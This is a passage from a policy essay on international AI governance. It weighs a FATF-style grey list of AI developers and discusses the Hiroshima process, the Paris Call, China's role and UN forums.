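- The **blacklist** is for countries that are not cooperating. FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks to business with them and, in some cases, stronger countermeasures.

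In February 2021, FATF had 19 countries on its grey list and two, Iran and North Korea, on its blacklist, according to *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). FATF grey-listed 78 countries at least once between 2000 and 2017.

### What grey-listing achieves and what it costs

Grey-listed countries often change their laws. The U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) credits the list with driving successful reforms, although FATF imposes no official sanctions on listed countries. Governments act partly because they fear the economic consequences of being listed. According to a La Trobe University study (2024), businesses and civil society groups in some countries used the threat of a listing to press their governments to comply.

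Economists disagree about how much a listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and found that money coming in from abroad fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui, using newer methods and several kinds of data, put the fall at between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. The effect of the list itself is hard to isolate because a country's finances may be deteriorating for the same reasons that it fails its evaluation, and banks may react before the announcement.

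Even the lower estimates are large for a poor country. One with an economy that produces $20 billion a quarter would lose $260–520 million in inflows each quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40–70% of the loss comes back after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

There is much less evidence that the lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial pressure and do not measure money laundering. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, with costly reforms that change little. AI regulators would face the same danger if they rewarded companies for having a testing policy without checking the tests.

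### Would a list work for AI?

FATF only has to publish a country's name on its grey list for banks to put pressure on that country. Banks' own regulators expect them to watch for money laundering, and a customer in a listed country means more checks and a greater risk of trouble, so many banks find it cheaper to drop the customer.

AI has no equally good substitute for the banks.

| Possible enforcer | What it could refuse | Why it might not |
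|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing companies | Computing power | The largest also develop AI models or invest in developers |
| Business customers | Contracts | Changing supplier is expensive, and few laws penalise them for a supplier's poor safety record |
| Insurers | Cover, or a low premium | They have few past losses from which to calculate a price |
| Governments | Contracts or access to their markets | They may want the technology or fear retaliation from the developer's home country |

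Governments could pass laws that make organizations using AI models help with enforcement. If a hospital had to justify using a model from a listed developer, as a bank has to justify taking on a risky customer, many hospitals would choose another. The list would need careful rules of evidence and a right of appeal, because a company listed by mistake could lose a great deal of business.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. A list of countries with weak AI oversight would probably likewise put pressure on countries with no frontier developer and very little on the United States or China. A list for AI should therefore name companies or models.

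The United States could block such a list at the G7 or the OECD if an American company were on it. A purely factual list would be easier to defend. It could show which frontier developers have no current HAIP report, which released a model without an outside test, and which missed a legal deadline for reporting an incident. A university or a group of willing governments could publish it without anyone's permission.

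FATF published its first recommendations in 1990 and its first blacklist in 2000, so it had ten years to agree on what countries should do before it punished any. AI evaluators have had guidance from the Network only since July 2026. A blacklist introduced now would probably punish developers for failing tests that experts still dispute.

### Who is outside

| | Takes part in | Outside |
|---|---|---|
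| Chinese government | UN, international standards bodies, AI summits, its own organisation in Shanghai | G7, OECD, GPAI, the Network, Paris Call |
| US government | G7, OECD, GPAI, the Network | Paris Call |
| Google | HAIP reporting (first round) and the Partners' Community | Paris Call |
| Meta | Voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit | HAIP reporting (first round), Paris Call |

The entries for the Paris Call, the declaration President Macron launched on 9 November, follow BetaKit's report of the position at signing, and more may sign later. The first accounts differ on whether Japan was an initial supporter. Global News includes it, but the Canadian prime minister's list of six governments does not.

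A company outside one arrangement may still be subject to another. Google and Meta have to follow the EU's AI Act when they offer models in Europe, whether or not they sign anything in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, although the US government didn't. Companies can therefore make commitments that their governments won't, but a government can still overrule a company's plans, as the US order to Anthropic in June showed.

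China's absence from both the OECD and the G7 is the largest gap. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution. China has since taken the lead in creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government could easily see a G7 testing standard as a trade barrier, particularly if it came with a list.

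Chinese officials have nevertheless joined work on safety when the forum was open to them. China signed the declaration at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, and nominated a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the same commitments as Google, Meta and OpenAI, including commitments to publish a safety framework and say which risks would be too serious to accept.

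### Reaching other countries through the Friends Group

Japan started the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the aims of the Hiroshima process. It had 57 countries by the start of 2026, and 69 plus the EU by August, according to 春夏冬. A separate Partners' Community is for companies, international bodies and civil society groups that help those governments. It started with 16 organisations in February 2025 and had 52 by October 2026. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists Google, OpenAI, the World Bank and the UN's development agency among them.

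The Friends Group has grown partly because joining is voluntary and does not require a government to pass a law or persuade its companies to report. At the start of the year, some members had no organisations eligible to report. 春夏冬 makes a similar point about Japan, arguing that adding members doesn't by itself produce more reports. The most obvious improvement would be to let organisations in every member country submit one.

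The group could also help countries that need practical advice more than another set of principles. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor et al., 2026) describes workshops the OECD has held with Southeast Asian governments, with support from Japan and the United Kingdom. Officials wanted help deciding what to do first and getting their ministries to work together. The OECD's policy toolkit for them is meant for learning and does not rank countries, which probably makes officials more willing to admit problems. A later peer review could build on that trust, but it would also have to publish criticism.

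### Other places to talk

| Venue | Who takes part | Mandate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence | Preliminary assessment in July 2026; full one due in 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discuss policy | A yearly meeting, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| AI summits | Countries and companies the host invites | Set by each host | The International AI Safety Report; several declarations |
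| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Discuss AI and warn each other | Agreed in September 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China | Cooperation on AI | Founded, with its base in Shanghai |

The UN has the widest membership, so it has the best claim to speak for countries that buy AI but don't build it. Agreement is also hardest to reach there. The UN's panel can publish findings without governments negotiating every sentence, so the panel may influence policy sooner than the dialogue does.

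The AI summits bring companies and rival governments together, but they have no permanent staff, and each host chooses a different focus. The signatures on a summit declaration show which governments supported the text, but they are weak evidence of who will test models.

The US–China channel may matter most in an emergency because most leading developers are in those two countries. But it would not have helped in the Medicare case, because Australia needed to hear from OpenAI or Washington. American allies should have a channel of their own, and should also ask Washington to promise to pass on Chinese warnings that concern them.

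China and the G7 could also use the same definitions without joining the same organisation. The OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard are public, and Bucknall and colleagues judged such material relatively easy for rivals to share. If American and Chinese officials used these definitions on their channel, "serious incident" would mean much the same to both. The OECD would need to make that easy by publishing a Chinese translation without the G7's name on it.

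### Should a small club go first?

FATF shows what a small group can do. Sixteen members wrote its first rules, and China joined in 2007. If the founders had waited for every country to agree in 1989, they might still be negotiating. A small group can also share sensitive test results that governments would not send to every UN member. 春夏冬 reports that the French chair's statement in October stressed the G7's role in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models.

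The case against a club is partly about fairness. Most grey-listed countries had no part in writing FATF's first rules, yet they pay much of the cost of enforcing them. Governments that had no say in AI rules may reasonably refuse to apply them, or may prefer the organisation in Shanghai. Developers could then choose the easier of two competing sets of tests. A club also can't keep out dangerous models, since people in member countries can download those released by careless developers elsewhere.

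A more immediate problem is that the United States, the G7 member most needed in such a club, is reluctant to join. The governments that signed the Paris Call are mostly customers of American developers. They can set conditions for selling in their own markets, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California without the company's consent or American help.

A small group should go first on work its members can do themselves, such as keeping an emergency contact list or repeating one another's tests. It should publish its requirements for joining from the start, so that other countries can earn a place by doing the work. Rules for everybody, including what counts as a reportable incident, need a wider forum, even if a small group writes the first draft.

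### Promises without regulators

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, has no objection to the content of the Paris Call, but he told Global News that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work", because such statements haven't worked before. Although it belongs to the Partners' Community, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) urged G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

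Supporters of voluntary agreements can reply that these agreements prepare the rules that regulators later enforce. FATF's recommendations are not legally binding either, but countries wrote them into national law, and bank regulators enforced those laws. A government drafting an AI law today can start from the Hiroshima code or the OECD's incident definitions, which makes its law more likely to be compatible with its neighbours' laws.

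The history of FATF supports both arguments. Its recommendations gave countries a common text, but they worked only because nearly every country already had a bank supervisor. Many countries have no supervisor for frontier AI developers, so a common text on its own will probably achieve much less. Signatories of the Paris Call could begin to fix this at home. Canada, for example, has promised better incident warnings, and it could follow Australia's decision to make incident reporting compulsory and give a named agency the staff to read the reports.
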